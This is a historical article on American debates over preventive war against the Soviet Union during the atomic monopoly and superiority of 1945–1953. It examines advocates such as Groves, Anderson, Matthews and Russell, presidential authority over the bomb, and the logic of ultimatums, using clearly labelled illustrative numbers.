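# Preventive war and the American atomic monopoly, 1945–1953

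## What the American atomic monopoly was and what preventive war means

The American atomic monopoly was the period when only the United States had atomic weapons, from August 1945, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. During the monopoly, and for some years afterwards while the American lead remained large, some military officers, officials, members of Congress and writers argued that the country should use its advantage before losing it. Some wanted to attack the Soviet Union outright, while others favoured an ultimatum threatening atomic attack unless Moscow accepted inspection, disarmament or a political settlement. Presidents Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower declined to start a war. Their policies relied on containment, which meant blocking Soviet expansion without war and waiting for the Soviet system to change, and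 on deterrence, which meant preventing an attack by threatening retaliation.

The strategist Bernard Brodie remembered preventive war as a "live issue" among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans (quoted in Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). But that minority included a serving secretary of the Navy and the head of the Air War College.

### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

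A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its enemy to be stronger later, though no enemy attack is imminent. A pre-emptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes an enemy attack is under way or about to come. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two by motive: a pre-empting state wants to strike first rather than second, and a state waging preventive war wants to fight sooner rather than later. The standard example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, launched to forestall an assault by its neighbours. Israel's bombing of the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon and the Israeli government wanted to keep it from getting one.

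A government considering pre-emption has to judge the enemy's immediate intentions, often from troop movements that could equally be defensive, while one considering preventive war has to forecast the enemy's strength and intentions years ahead. *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?* (Prebeck, 1993) cites the political scientist Stephen Van Evera for a further distinction: either side gains by striking first when the danger is pre-emption, but when the danger is preventive war, one side wants war soon and the other wants to delay it. In the late 1940s, the Soviet Union was the side with reason to delay.

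American writers of the period often failed to distinguish preventive from pre-emptive war, partly because of their beliefs about bombers. As Gentile explains, airpower theorists held that no defence could stop a bomber force completely, so it was better to destroy the bombers and their bases on the ground. That argument applies equally whether the enemy plans to attack tomorrow or in five years. Major General Orvil Anderson, the main author of a Strategic Bombing Survey report on the air war against Japan, argued that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, and that destroying the force before its use is therefore defence. His definition treats a military build-up as an attack, which makes almost any preventive war pre-emptive.

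Pearl Harbor had also taught American planners to expect no warning. In December 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll reported that only offensive measures would generally be effective as defence. It asked the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". If an atomic attack might come without warning, a country that waited to strike until an attack was imminent might be hit before it could act.

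There was also a political reason. Americans liked to think that their country did not strike first, so officials who wanted to do so looked for defensive language. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) sent the Bikini report to the White House, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal attached a letter about the proposal to make atomic "retaliation" a presidential duty. The purpose of this retaliation was to prevent or hinder an atomic attack, so it could come before the enemy had attacked. Gentile reads the word as a hedge. His own definition of preventive war, striking an enemy that appears to threaten an air attack, is loose enough to include pre-emption.

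Later scholars have also used the terms inconsistently. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, notes that Alfred Vagts, in a 1956 book, called nearly every case "preventive war", while Richard Tuck, in a later book, called the same cases "preemption". A general's remark from 1946 that America must hit first is therefore weak evidence that he wanted a preventive war unless we also know when he expected the enemy to attack.

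### The preventive calculation

Stripped of its vocabulary, the case for preventive war is a comparison between the cost of fighting now and the cost of waiting. Attack now if

**C_now < p × C_later + L**

Here C_now is the expected cost of a war now, p is the chance of a later war if the state waits, and C_later is the cost of that later war. L is the cost of living beside an armed rival even if war never comes: arms spending, concessions made under threat, and the strain of permanent alert. L could look very large. Eisenhower wrote in September 1953 that an indefinite contest might drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

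**All the numbers in this example of the formula are invented**, and losses are in arbitrary units. Suppose a war now would cause a loss of 40, a later war has a 0.3 chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100, and living beside the rival causes a loss of 5. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.3 × 100 + 5 = 35, which is less than 40, so the state should wait. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

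| Change to the invented case | Cost of war now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 35 | Wait |
| Chance of later war rises to 0.4 | 40 | 45 | Attack |
| Chance of later war falls to 0.1 | 40 | 15 | Wait |
| Later war would cost 120 | 40 | 41 | Attack |
| Living beside the rival costs 12 | 40 | 42 | Attack |
| War now would cost 30 | 30 | 35 | Attack |

With the original costs, the answer changes at a probability of 0.35, since (40 − 5) ÷ 100 = 0.35. Below that, the state should wait. Much of the debate about preventive war was about whether the United States was above or below such a threshold, though hardly anyone expressed it mathematically.

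The argument depends most on p, the probability of a later war. Someone who regards war as inevitable sets p at 1 and needs only to show that the later war would be worse. *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes this outlook as a choice between winning a war now and losing one later. But, as RAND points out, a distant attack is seldom truly inevitable, because much can happen in the meantime to avert it. A state that waits may also keep the option of pre-empting if an attack does become imminent, which could make the later war less damaging.

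The cost of war now is an average over very different outcomes. In the invented case, 40 could stand for an even chance of a quick victory costing 10 and a long war costing 70. If the chance of quick victory rose to 0.7, the average would drop to 28 and attack would be the better choice under the formula. The decision therefore depends on a military judgement of what the available bombs could do. It also depends on whether victory would last. If the defeated enemy had a one-in-ten chance of recovering and fighting a second war that cost 100, the cost of attacking would rise by 10, and the probability at which attack becomes worthwhile would rise from 0.35 to 0.45.

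Forecasts of the rival's growth can be wrong. German leaders went to war in 1914 partly because they believed Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, but RAND notes that they had overestimated the pace of Russian development. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. A planner who counts only American deaths will expect much smaller losses from war now than one who also counts Soviet civilians or the West Europeans in the Soviet army's path. The formula is irrelevant to anyone who thinks starting such a war is wrong however small the losses.

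### Monopoly, superiority and the hydrogen bomb

The years from 1945 to 1953 fall into three parts. During the monopoly, from August 1945 to August 1949, the Soviet Union could not retaliate against an atomic attack with atomic weapons of its own, though its army could still march west. From August 1949 to late 1952, both countries had the bomb, but the United States had atomic superiority because it had far more bombs and better means of delivering them. Prebeck notes that the Soviet Union had few weapons and no intercontinental system to carry them to the United States.

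An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones, and its power has no theoretical limit. The United States tested a fusion device on 1 November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon that used fusion fuel in August 1953. The United States still had more bombs, but each Soviet bomb that got through could now do far more damage, which increased the harm from a later war in the formula.

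Talk of preventive war continued after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 because the test did not give Moscow the power to devastate the United States. American planners thought that danger was still some years away. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategy review that Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote in early 1950, called the day the Soviet stockpile reached 200 bombs "a critical date", because 100 bombs delivered on American targets would seriously damage the country. It identified 1954 as the time of greatest danger. Anyone who accepted that forecast could believe that the United States had a few years of advantage left. The advantage even grew for a time. By RAND's account, the American stockpile roughly quadrupled between 1950 and the summer of 1953.

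RAND finds no sign that calls for preventive war increased immediately after the test. They grew louder after June 1950, when North Korea invaded South Korea and officials in Washington believed Moscow was behind the invasion. In August Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, told an audience in Boston that the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson, by then the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war to a reporter and lost his post. After China entered the war that autumn, Walter Bedell Smith, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, asked his colleagues on the National Security Council at what point the country would be driven to attack the problem "at its heart, namely Moscow".

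The North Korean invasion looked like evidence of what Moscow was willing to do, whereas a Soviet bomb was evidence of what it would be able to do. After the invasion, an observer who had put the chance of a later war at 0.3 might have raised it to 0.4, and the invented case above shows how much that change can matter. Still, it was a large inference to conclude from an invasion by North Korea that Stalin wanted a general war.

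The main dates, several of them from the reference work American Foreign Relations, are these:

- **6 and 9 August 1945:** The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **March 1946:** The Truman administration establishes Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would deliver atomic weapons.
- **June 1946:** Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. The Soviet delegate offers a rival plan without inspections.
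- **June 1948 to May 1949:** The Soviet Union blockades the land routes to West Berlin.
- **September 1948:** The National Security Council adopts NSC 30, its paper on atomic warfare.
- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- **January 1950:** Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb and a review of strategy, which becomes NSC 68.
- **June 1950:** The Korean War begins.
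- **1 November 1952:** The United States tests a fusion device.
- **January 1953:** Eisenhower succeeds Truman.
- **August 1953:** The Soviet Union tests a weapon that uses fusion fuel.

### Who held authority over the bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium used to make bombs, to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so the armed services did not own the bombs they planned to drop. The act, quoted in a staff study in FRUS (1952), the State Department's published record of foreign policy, let the president direct the commission to deliver material or finished weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". A secret wartime agreement also required the United States and Britain to get each other's consent before using atomic weapons. Britain gave up its right of consent in December 1947, according to American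 Foreign Relations.

The Joint Chiefs drew up the war plans. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949* (Condit, 1996) describes the Chiefs as military advisers and planners. When they forwarded the Bikini report, they acknowledged that a turn towards preventive war was a political decision for the president. The National Security Council, created in 1947, was the president's committee on foreign and military policy. Its numbered papers became policy when he approved them.

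Yet nobody had written down who could order an atomic attack. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked for a ruling on whether the Joint Chiefs might act "on their own initiative" or whether the decision belonged to the president or some other agent of the government. His request appears in *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, an entry in The President and the Bomb, a documentary project on presidential control of nuclear weapons. The State Department noted that the question had never officially come before it. One of its officials thought that authority must lie with the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs, which left open who would decide if the three disagreed.

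The National Security Council answered in September with *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, or NSC 30. The paper required the military to be ready to use atomic weapons and to plan accordingly, but left the decision to use them in a war to the "Chief Executive" alone. The council declined to settle in advance whether, when or in what circumstances he should do so. It reasoned that nobody could foresee the character of a future war, and that a public debate might force a moral question on Americans before they understood what was at stake. Above all, it wanted Soviet leaders never to have reason to think that the United States might hold back, since that could provoke the aggression that American policy aimed to prevent.

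NSC 30 covered the use of atomic bombs once war had begun. It neither authorised the United States to start a war nor ruled that out. The Constitution gave Congress the power to declare war, but a public debate there would have made a surprise attack difficult. In practice the decision lay with the president, so anyone who wanted a preventive atomic war had to persuade Truman or, from January 1953, Eisenhower.

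## The case for attacking the Soviet Union first

Hardly any advocate of preventive war set out the whole argument in one place, but their memoranda, lectures and speeches together make the following case. The Soviet Union is already hostile, and negotiation will not change that. It will get the atomic bomb. No defence can stop every atomic bomber, so some will reach American cities. Whoever strikes first will win an atomic war, because the victim will have too little left to strike back with. The American advantage shrinks each year. Anyone who accepts all of this expects a war in which the United States either strikes first while it is strong or is struck first later.

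Each premise changes a different part of the preventive calculation. Soviet hostility raises p, the chance of a later war. A Soviet bomb and the lack of any defence against it increase the damage the United States would suffer in that war. If the first strike decides the war, the United States would suffer little by attacking now but would be ruined by a later war that Moscow begins. The shrinking American advantage makes the decision urgent, since a country with a permanent lead could wait to see whether its rival meant to attack.

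The argument needs all of these premises. If the Soviet Union were not hostile, its bomb would be no more alarming than a British one. If the first strike did not decide the war, attacking Soviet cities would only start a long war with the Soviet army in Western Europe. Most Americans who reasoned this way held some of the premises firmly and left others unstated, and several did not go on to endorse an attack.

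### The five premises

By 1950 few people in Washington doubted Soviet hostility. About seven months into the Korean War, Stuart Symington, who chaired the National Security Resources Board, the body that planned mobilisation, sent Truman a memorandum titled *Current History of National Planning Policy*. In it he wrote that the United States and its allies "are at war with the Soviets". He was arguing that diplomacy, the economy and the armed forces needed to be planned together, and someone could fully agree with that without wanting to attack the Soviet Union first. Taken literally, though, his sentence means that the war had already begun, which removes the question of who would start it.

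The case for preventive war also assumes that the hostility will end in war, which is much harder to show. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who argued by analogy with the 1930s that if the democracies should have fought Hitler before he was ready, they should deal with Stalin while they alone had the bomb. The analogy works only if Stalin was as willing to gamble as Hitler, and the diplomat George Kennan thought he was much less willing. The military's own studies did not support the claim that war was inevitable either. Gentile reports that they predicted the Soviets would avoid a major conflict for several years, and that a war, if one came, would result from a Soviet miscalculation.

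The least controversial premise was that the Soviet Union would get the bomb, though people disagreed about when. In January 1947 Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans and operations, told the National War College that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, nobody had to argue this premise.

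The fullest case for the next two premises comes from the board that evaluated Operation Crossroads, the two atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. Its report appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947). The board granted that fighters, radar and anti-aircraft guns might be effective with enough warning, but it thought the United States was too large and had too many targets for them to protect. Engineers could bury or disperse a small military plant but not a city.

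The board reasoned that surprise had grown more valuable as weapons became more powerful. An aggressor who dropped enough atomic bombs on vital targets in the first assault could now ensure the defeat of an initially stronger country. But the attacker had to strike so suddenly that the victim could not retaliate successfully, because there would be "little solace in ultimate victory" if retaliation had ruined the victor. An American first strike would have had to meet the same condition. Before 1949 that meant stopping the Soviet army from taking Western Europe, and afterwards it also meant finding the Soviet bombs.

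As early as 1946, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* forecast that American pre-eminence would wane with time. The United States was building bombs faster than the Soviet Union, and its stockpile was growing quickly, but advocates of preventive war argued that this lead would not last as a military advantage. Time's *Background For War* (1950), a summary of the arguments for and against preventive war, cited the magazine's comment of August 1945 that a lead in numbers would become meaningless once 500 bombs were as decisive as 50,000. It reported that most military men now expected the Soviets soon to have a couple of hundred, enough to destroy the centres of American industry and technology.

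A country can lose its advantage even as it builds more bombs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 bombs on target would cripple either country and that half of all bombs reach their targets.

| | American bombs | Soviet bombs | American bombs on target | Soviet bombs on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early year | 400 | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Later year | 1,600 | 200 | 800 | 100 |

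Only the United States can cripple its opponent in the early year, but both countries can in the later year, even though the American lead rises from 380 bombs to 1,400. On these assumptions, the extra 1,200 American bombs bring no benefit. The weak point in this argument is its assumption that every bomb is used on a city or a factory. If the United States could use its additional bombs to destroy Soviet bombers on their airfields, fewer Soviet bombs would get through, and the lead would still have some value.

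### Groves and the bomb in untrusted hands

In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote a memorandum on how atomic weapons would affect the future army. He argued that a truly realistic United States would not let any foreign power make or possess atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally in which Americans had absolute confidence. If any other country began to make them, he wrote, the United States would destroy that country's capacity to do so before it became a threat. The memorandum opens the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, its official collection of papers on the subject for 1946.

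Groves would have acted when a state started to manufacture bombs, well before it had one and whether or not it had shown any wish to attack. His rule was therefore plainly preventive rather than pre-emptive. It applied to any state the United States did not trust, even one that was not hostile, so it covered neutrals and former allies as well as the Soviet Union.

However, he was describing what a realistic country would do, and he did not think the United States was one. The memorandum strongly suggests that the officer who knew most about building the bomb considered a preventive attack the logical policy, but it does little to show that he asked anyone to carry one out.

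### The Crossroads report

In February 1946, Admiral William Leahy instructed the Crossroads board to pay particular attention to the strategic implications of the tests. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the board. Its other members included Wedemeyer, Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie and Thomas Farrell, who had been Groves's deputy in the Manhattan Project.

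The board held its last meeting in June 1947, and Truman's naval aide had a copy of its report by 30 July, as Rear Admiral William Parsons (1947) told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Gentile dates the report to December, but the December document was a paper in which the Joint Chiefs proposed a public version.

The board argued that, until Congress declared war, the president had a duty to act "only after the loss of American lives or treasure", which would be too late against atomic bombs. It saw no reason to amend the Constitution and accepted that Congress could never give away its power to make war. It therefore proposed that Congress define aggression and "incipient" attack in advance and turn the definition into standing orders. When the facts met the definition, the president would have a duty to strike after consulting his Cabinet. Congress would revise the definition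 as conditions changed and decide whether to publish it or keep it secret.

If the definition had been secret, a rival would not have known which actions would trigger an attack and could not have chosen to avoid them. The orders would therefore have led to attacks without deterring anyone.

Most of the board's wording concerns a state "readying" an atomic attack, which is pre-emption. But in one paragraph the board says that one nation's processing and stockpiling of fissionable material might not amount to incipient attack, while the same acts by another nation at another time might "call for swift action in the national defense". This goes well beyond pre-emption, because a country stockpiling uranium may be years from attacking anyone. It is a more cautious version of the position Groves took in 1946, that what matters is who is building the bomb.

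Later descriptions of the report emphasize different passages. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, describes it as a call for Congress to give presidents licence for preventive war against adversaries acquiring nuclear weapons. The National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads* describes it as containing the seeds of "preemptive strikes". The stockpiling paragraph supports the Archive's description, though "licence" is not quite right, because the board wanted to require the president to act on definitions written by Congress. The museum's word "preemptive" fits the rest of the proposal better.

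The board did not ask for a war in 1947 either. It called for outlawing all war and putting weapons of mass destruction under international control, and it considered a peace kept by fear a poor substitute for one built on agreement. It also thought the United States could keep its dominance through "unflagging effort" in science and engineering. If it could, the case for preventive war was much less urgent, because the American lead need not run out.

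### How the report reached Truman

In the December paper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the secretary of defense to point out to Truman, before he released the report, the paragraphs on aggression and presidential duty, which they had bracketed. They considered these passages "basically of a political nature and thus beyond their purview". They were asking the president whether the public should read the paragraphs, and they neither endorsed the doctrine nor argued against it. Gentile reads more into the paper, taking it to show that the Joint Chiefs agreed Truman should consider reorienting national strategy towards a first strike.

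Compton had foreseen that Truman might say no, and he proposed alternative wording in case he did. The board's text said the United States needed enough atomic weapons to deter an enemy or, if the enemy "prepares an attack", to overwhelm him before he could do significant damage. Compton's alternative replaced "prepares an attack" with "attacks", so that the text described a response to an attack instead of a pre-emptive strike. The Chiefs agreed to the change.

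In his letter to the Chiefs, Compton wrote that the board had already achieved part of its purpose by bringing the matter to the president's attention. The members all agreed that the public should hear about it too, but they differed on when and how. One of them, the chemist Bradley Dewey, felt so strongly that he planned a statement of his own. Dewey and Compton had accepted their appointments only on the understanding with James Forrestal that they could speak publicly about policy.

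The word "retaliation" in Forrestal's covering letter came from the board, which had recommended "atomic bomb retaliation" whenever this was necessary "to prevent or frustrate" an atomic attack. Gentile reads the word as a hedge, but Forrestal was probably just summarising the recommendation. He passed the proposal on, but his letter doesn't show whether he liked it.

### Ofstie, Anderson and the airpower argument

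In April 1948, less than a year after he signed the Crossroads report, Ofstie sent a classified memorandum to the Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the secretary of the Navy. According to Gentile, he strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons and was content with "knock[ing] hell out of Moscow". He also hinted at a surprise attack with bacteria if there was evidence that the Soviets meant to use biological weapons themselves. The biological attack was closer to pre-emption because it depended on such evidence, whereas the atomic war did not. Ofstie is the clearest case inside the government of an officer who moved from the premises of the Crossroads report to recommending war.

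Three other texts of the time favour striking early but do not propose that the United States start a war at a time of its choosing. In a February 1947 memorandum on industrial mobilisation, the Joint Chiefs wrote that "early U.S. entry will yield important military advantages", but they were considering a situation in which the country had recognised that war was "practically at hand". A 1947 article in the Air Force's professional journal, which Gentile cites, recommended one-way bombing missions against the Soviet Union and called "the first offense in force" the best defence. A year later, in the same journal, Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wanted to educate the public about atomic danger so that the country's leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack.

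Many officers also assumed that the Soviets would begin a war, if they chose one, with a surprise attack on American cities. Gentile calls this "reverse-preventive war", because it attributed to Moscow the plan that American airmen found attractive. The assumption fits poorly with the claim that the American advantage was shrinking. If time favoured the Soviet Union, its leaders had good reason to wait until they were strong. An advocate could reply that the attack would come later, when the Soviet stockpile was large enough, but could then no longer suggest that America was in immediate danger.

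Anderson defined a hostile build-up as an act of war, which let him call an attack defensive even if the danger was distant. As commandant of the Air War College from 1947, he made similar arguments in his lectures.

The problem with Anderson's definition is that Moscow could use it too. Strategic Air Command could destroy the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders could believe that Americans intended it for that purpose. Anderson's rule would then have entitled them to bomb its airfields. He could answer that American intentions were peaceful, but his case would then depend on a judgement about each side's intentions, and the existence of a bomber force would not be enough to justify an attack.

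### Congress, Matthews and the "five A-bomb nests"

In January 1950 Jack McFall, the assistant secretary of state who handled relations with Congress, warned his superiors in a memorandum that some members had begun to ask whether the country should fight now and get it over with before it was too late. He was writing five months after the Soviet atomic test, and his memorandum shows that this mood predated the Korean War. It is, however, second-hand evidence of what politicians said in private, and members could ask the question without having to vote on it.

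Matthews, the Navy secretary, spoke in Boston on 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War. He wanted the United States to reverse "the traditional attitude of a democracy" and proclaim that its objective was a world at peace. He said it should do whatever this required, even start a war. Time quoted him as recommending "a war of aggression for peace", with an ellipsis in the middle. The magazine probably joined two separate phrases, since Matthews had also told his audience that Americans would become the first "aggressors for peace".

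Matthews wanted to make the Soviet Union cooperate and would accept war as the means, which puts him close to those who favoured an ultimatum. Unlike the officers, he did not base his case in these passages on bombers, the importance of striking first or a date when the American lead would run out. His argument therefore depended less on timing and would have applied equally well in 1946 or 1953.

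The State Department disowned the speech within two days, saying that it had not cleared the text, that Matthews's views did not represent American policy and that the United States did not favour starting a war of any kind. Matthews nevertheless stayed in office until the following summer.

About a week after the Boston speech, a newspaper in Montgomery, Alabama, the home of the Air War College, printed an interview with Anderson. "Give me the order to do it," he said, "and I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." He said he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, suspended him on 1 September.

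Anderson had been teaching much the same doctrine to officers for three years. In Gentile's account, he lost his post for saying it in public, where it challenged the policy of containment and frightened people. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to him the next day that the affair had put his view before the nation more forcefully than anything else could have. The two episodes together did make preventive war a subject for the national press, just as the administration was trying to end the discussion.

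Anderson also made a definite military claim in the interview, and Time challenged it. The magazine argued that by "nests" he must have meant the plants that made the bombs, because he could hardly hope to find the bombs that the Soviets had already made and hidden. It guessed that they had more than 10 and fewer than 60. A week of successful raids might therefore stop Soviet production but still leave Moscow with "a means of dreadful retaliation". Meanwhile the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe, which Time judged to be worth more to Moscow than every Soviet target American bombers could destroy. Time fairly conceded that the military case for preventive war would be hard to answer if a first strike really could destroy Soviet atomic power. Anderson's argument was strongest before August 1949, when the Soviets had plants to bomb but no stockpile, but he did not make it publicly until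 a year later.

### Von Neumann's remark

The best-known remark in favour of preventive war comes from John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found game theory and worked on the atomic bomb. If someone suggested bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he said, he would ask why not today, and if they suggested five o'clock today, he would ask why not one o'clock. The journalist Clay Blair reported the remark in a profile for Life magazine and dated it to 1950. The profile appeared in February 1957, a couple of weeks after von Neumann died, so he could not confirm or correct it.

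Blair also described him as one of the few scientists who advocated preventive war, so the remark is not the only evidence of his view, and there is no particular reason to think it was invented. Still, a witty line that a journalist printed seven years after the event deserves less weight than the memorandum Ofstie wrote for officials to act on.

The remark is persuasive only to people who already favour an attack, since it contains no reason for attacking, only a challenge to justify waiting. Even they may have a good reason to wait. The best date for a preventive war is the one at which expected losses are lowest, and that date is today only if expected losses have already begun to rise. In 1950 the American stockpile was still growing fast, so a cold-blooded planner might well have preferred 1952. Game theory can be used only to work out what follows from assumed losses and probabilities,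 so it did not itself recommend the attack, although people sometimes retell the story as if it had. The belief that war was certain came from von Neumann's view of the Soviet Union.

### Proposals to start a war and plans to strike early

The advocates differ in what they assumed, in what they proposed and in how well the record documents them.

| Advocate | Premises stressed | Proposal | Evidence |
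|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, 1946 | Untrusted states may build the bomb and become a threat | Destroy their capacity early, if the country were realistic | His own memorandum |
| Crossroads board, 1947 | Others will get the bomb; no defence; first blow decides | Standing orders to strike a state readying an attack, perhaps one stockpiling material | The board's report |
| Ofstie, 1948 | Those of the board, which he had signed | Preventive atomic war | Classified memorandum, as Gentile describes it |
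| Members of Congress, January 1950 | Shrinking advantage | Fight soon | McFall's account of private talk |
| Matthews, August 1950 | Soviet refusal to cooperate | Willingness to start a war to compel peace | Public speech |
| Anderson, 1947–1950 | Hostility; no defence; first blow decides | Bomb the Soviet atomic plants | Published report, lectures and interview |
| Von Neumann, 1950 | War is certain; delay only costs | Bomb at once | Profile printed after his death |

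Only Ofstie, Matthews and Anderson are recorded at the time as proposing that the United States start a war, or be willing to start one. They were an admiral, a civilian secretary and a general, so the idea had serious support, but their proposals did not amount to a plan that the government considered adopting.

The war plans of the period covered how to fight the Soviet Union, not whether to start a war, which was for others to decide. Gentile nevertheless brings them under the title *Planning for Preventive War*. Plans such as Pincher and Broiler provided for a prompt atomic air offensive against Soviet industry if war came. Staff officers wrote them because they expected any such war to be total. In April 1947 George Lincoln, who headed the Joint Chiefs' strategic planners, called such a war "the equivalent of an Armageddon".

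The same caution applies to slogans. Near the start of his article, Gentile quotes Anderson as saying, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Gentile's note dates the interview to September 1943. If that date is right, Anderson said this when the Soviet Union was an ally and nobody had an atomic bomb, although it sounds like a motto for preventive war against the Soviet Union.

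## The case for an ultimatum, and whether atomic threats worked

Some people who accepted most of the case for attacking the Soviet Union hoped the United States would never have to do it. They wanted Washington to present its terms while it alone had the bomb, and to go to war only if Moscow refused. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, wanted the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and Winston Churchill wanted the Soviet army out of eastern Germany. Both men thought Stalin would probably give way to a weapon he could not match.

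An officer planning an attack had to judge what American bombs could do. Someone proposing an ultimatum also had to judge whether Stalin would believe the threat and whether he would submit rather than fight. They still had to judge what the bombs could do, because the threat might fail.

### Why credibility was the weak point

The invented example used earlier to explain the preventive calculation put the loss from waiting at 35 and the loss from attacking at 40. An ultimatum adds three possible outcomes, also with invented numbers.

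| Course of events | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|
| No threat, and the United States waits | 35 |
| Attack without warning | 40 |
| Ultimatum, and Moscow yields | 5 |
| Ultimatum, Moscow refuses, and the United States fights | 45 |
| Ultimatum, Moscow refuses, and the United States backs down | 38 |

War after a refused ultimatum is worse for the United States than an attack without warning, because the ultimatum gives up the surprise that the Crossroads board had thought essential to an atomic attack. Moscow could prepare its defences before the deadline, or send its army into Western Europe. Backing down is a little worse than never having made the threat, because nobody would take the next threat as seriously.

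If Washington is certain to carry out the threat, the ultimatum is better than waiting whenever the chance that Moscow yields is above one in four. At exactly one in four, the expected loss from the ultimatum is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 45 = 35, the same as the loss from waiting. But once Moscow has refused, Washington will back down, because it loses 38 by backing down and 45 by fighting. A Soviet leader who can work this out will refuse, and the United States will be worse off than if it had made no threat, losing 38 instead of 35.

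With these costs, the threat is credible if American leaders put the chance of a later war above 0.37, because they would then carry it out. But if they put that chance above 0.35, they already prefer an immediate attack to waiting. In this example, then, only a government that already favors preventive war can make a credible ultimatum.

A government might escape this difficulty by making retreat more humiliating, for instance by announcing its deadline publicly. If humiliation added 12 to the loss from waiting instead of 3, backing down would mean a loss of 47 and Washington would fight. The threat would then be credible, but the government would have committed itself to a war it would rather have avoided. Even NSC 68, which advocated containment, warned that the policy would be a bluff without superior military strength.

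### Russell's statements, 1945–1948

Russell had gone to prison in 1918 for his opposition to the First World War. Three days after Hiroshima, he was writing an article about the atomic bomb, which a Glasgow paper printed on 18 August. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) wanted an international authority with the sole power to make such weapons, but he doubted that either Washington or Moscow would agree to one. He suggested, as a less desirable possibility, that Americans could use their "position of temporary superiority" to insist on disarmament everywhere except in the United States and among its close allies. He thought this might require one or two wars, but that they would be brief and end in American victory. He did not expect Washington to take this course, because he feared that respect for international justice would hold it back.

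On 1 September Russell wrote to a friend, Gamel Brenan, that only an American war on Russia within two years, fought to establish a world empire, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, cites this letter as proof that Russell rejected an unconditional attack from the start.

By 20 October, however, Russell had proposed an ultimatum. In the magazine Cavalcade he called for a confederation that would control armaments. He argued that it could justly go to war with a state that refused to join if peaceful persuasion had failed, the war could be won without complete exhaustion, the confederation was democratic, and the purpose was to create a system that made future wars less likely. He wrote that these conditions would be met if the Soviet Union still refused after time for "mature consideration", and that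 a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find". The remark about a pretext is hard to reconcile with the view that he was thinking only of defence.

Over the next two years he repeated the proposal in speeches and articles, usually saying that Moscow would probably comply. He told the Royal Empire Society in December 1947 that the West should build an alliance strong enough to offer Russia a choice between joining it and war, and that he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". He also feared what would follow if nothing was done. According to *Europe's Fate in New War*, a press report of his lecture in Amsterdam that October, he expected that if war came after Russia had a store of bombs, Russian troops would end up occupying western continental Europe while America bombed it and Russia bombed Britain.

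He became less confident in the threat in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and as the Soviets kept refusing the American plan for atomic control. In March he still recommended the threat but offered "no opinion" on whether it would succeed. In an April article for the magazine Horizon, he ranked the possible futures from best to worst: an agreement to divide the world into separate zones, an early war that America won, a Russian victory, and a draw. He wrote that he expected a war.

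On 5 May Russell went further in a private letter to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille. "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established," he wrote, and he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Excerpts appear in BRACERS, the online catalogue of Russell's correspondence. Hayhurst also quotes Russell's fear that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would send almost the whole educated population to labour camps. Russell wrote that he hoped he was wrong.

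The public statement that caused the most trouble came on 20 November 1948, when Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. He recommended strengthening the Western alliance until the Russians saw that they could not win a war. Asked afterwards about Britain's chances of surviving another war, he answered that there were three alternatives if "the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He ruled out submission and said that the choice between the other two was clear, to him at least. Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered Russell as having advocated a nuclear attack.

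### What Russell denied, and what scholars dispute

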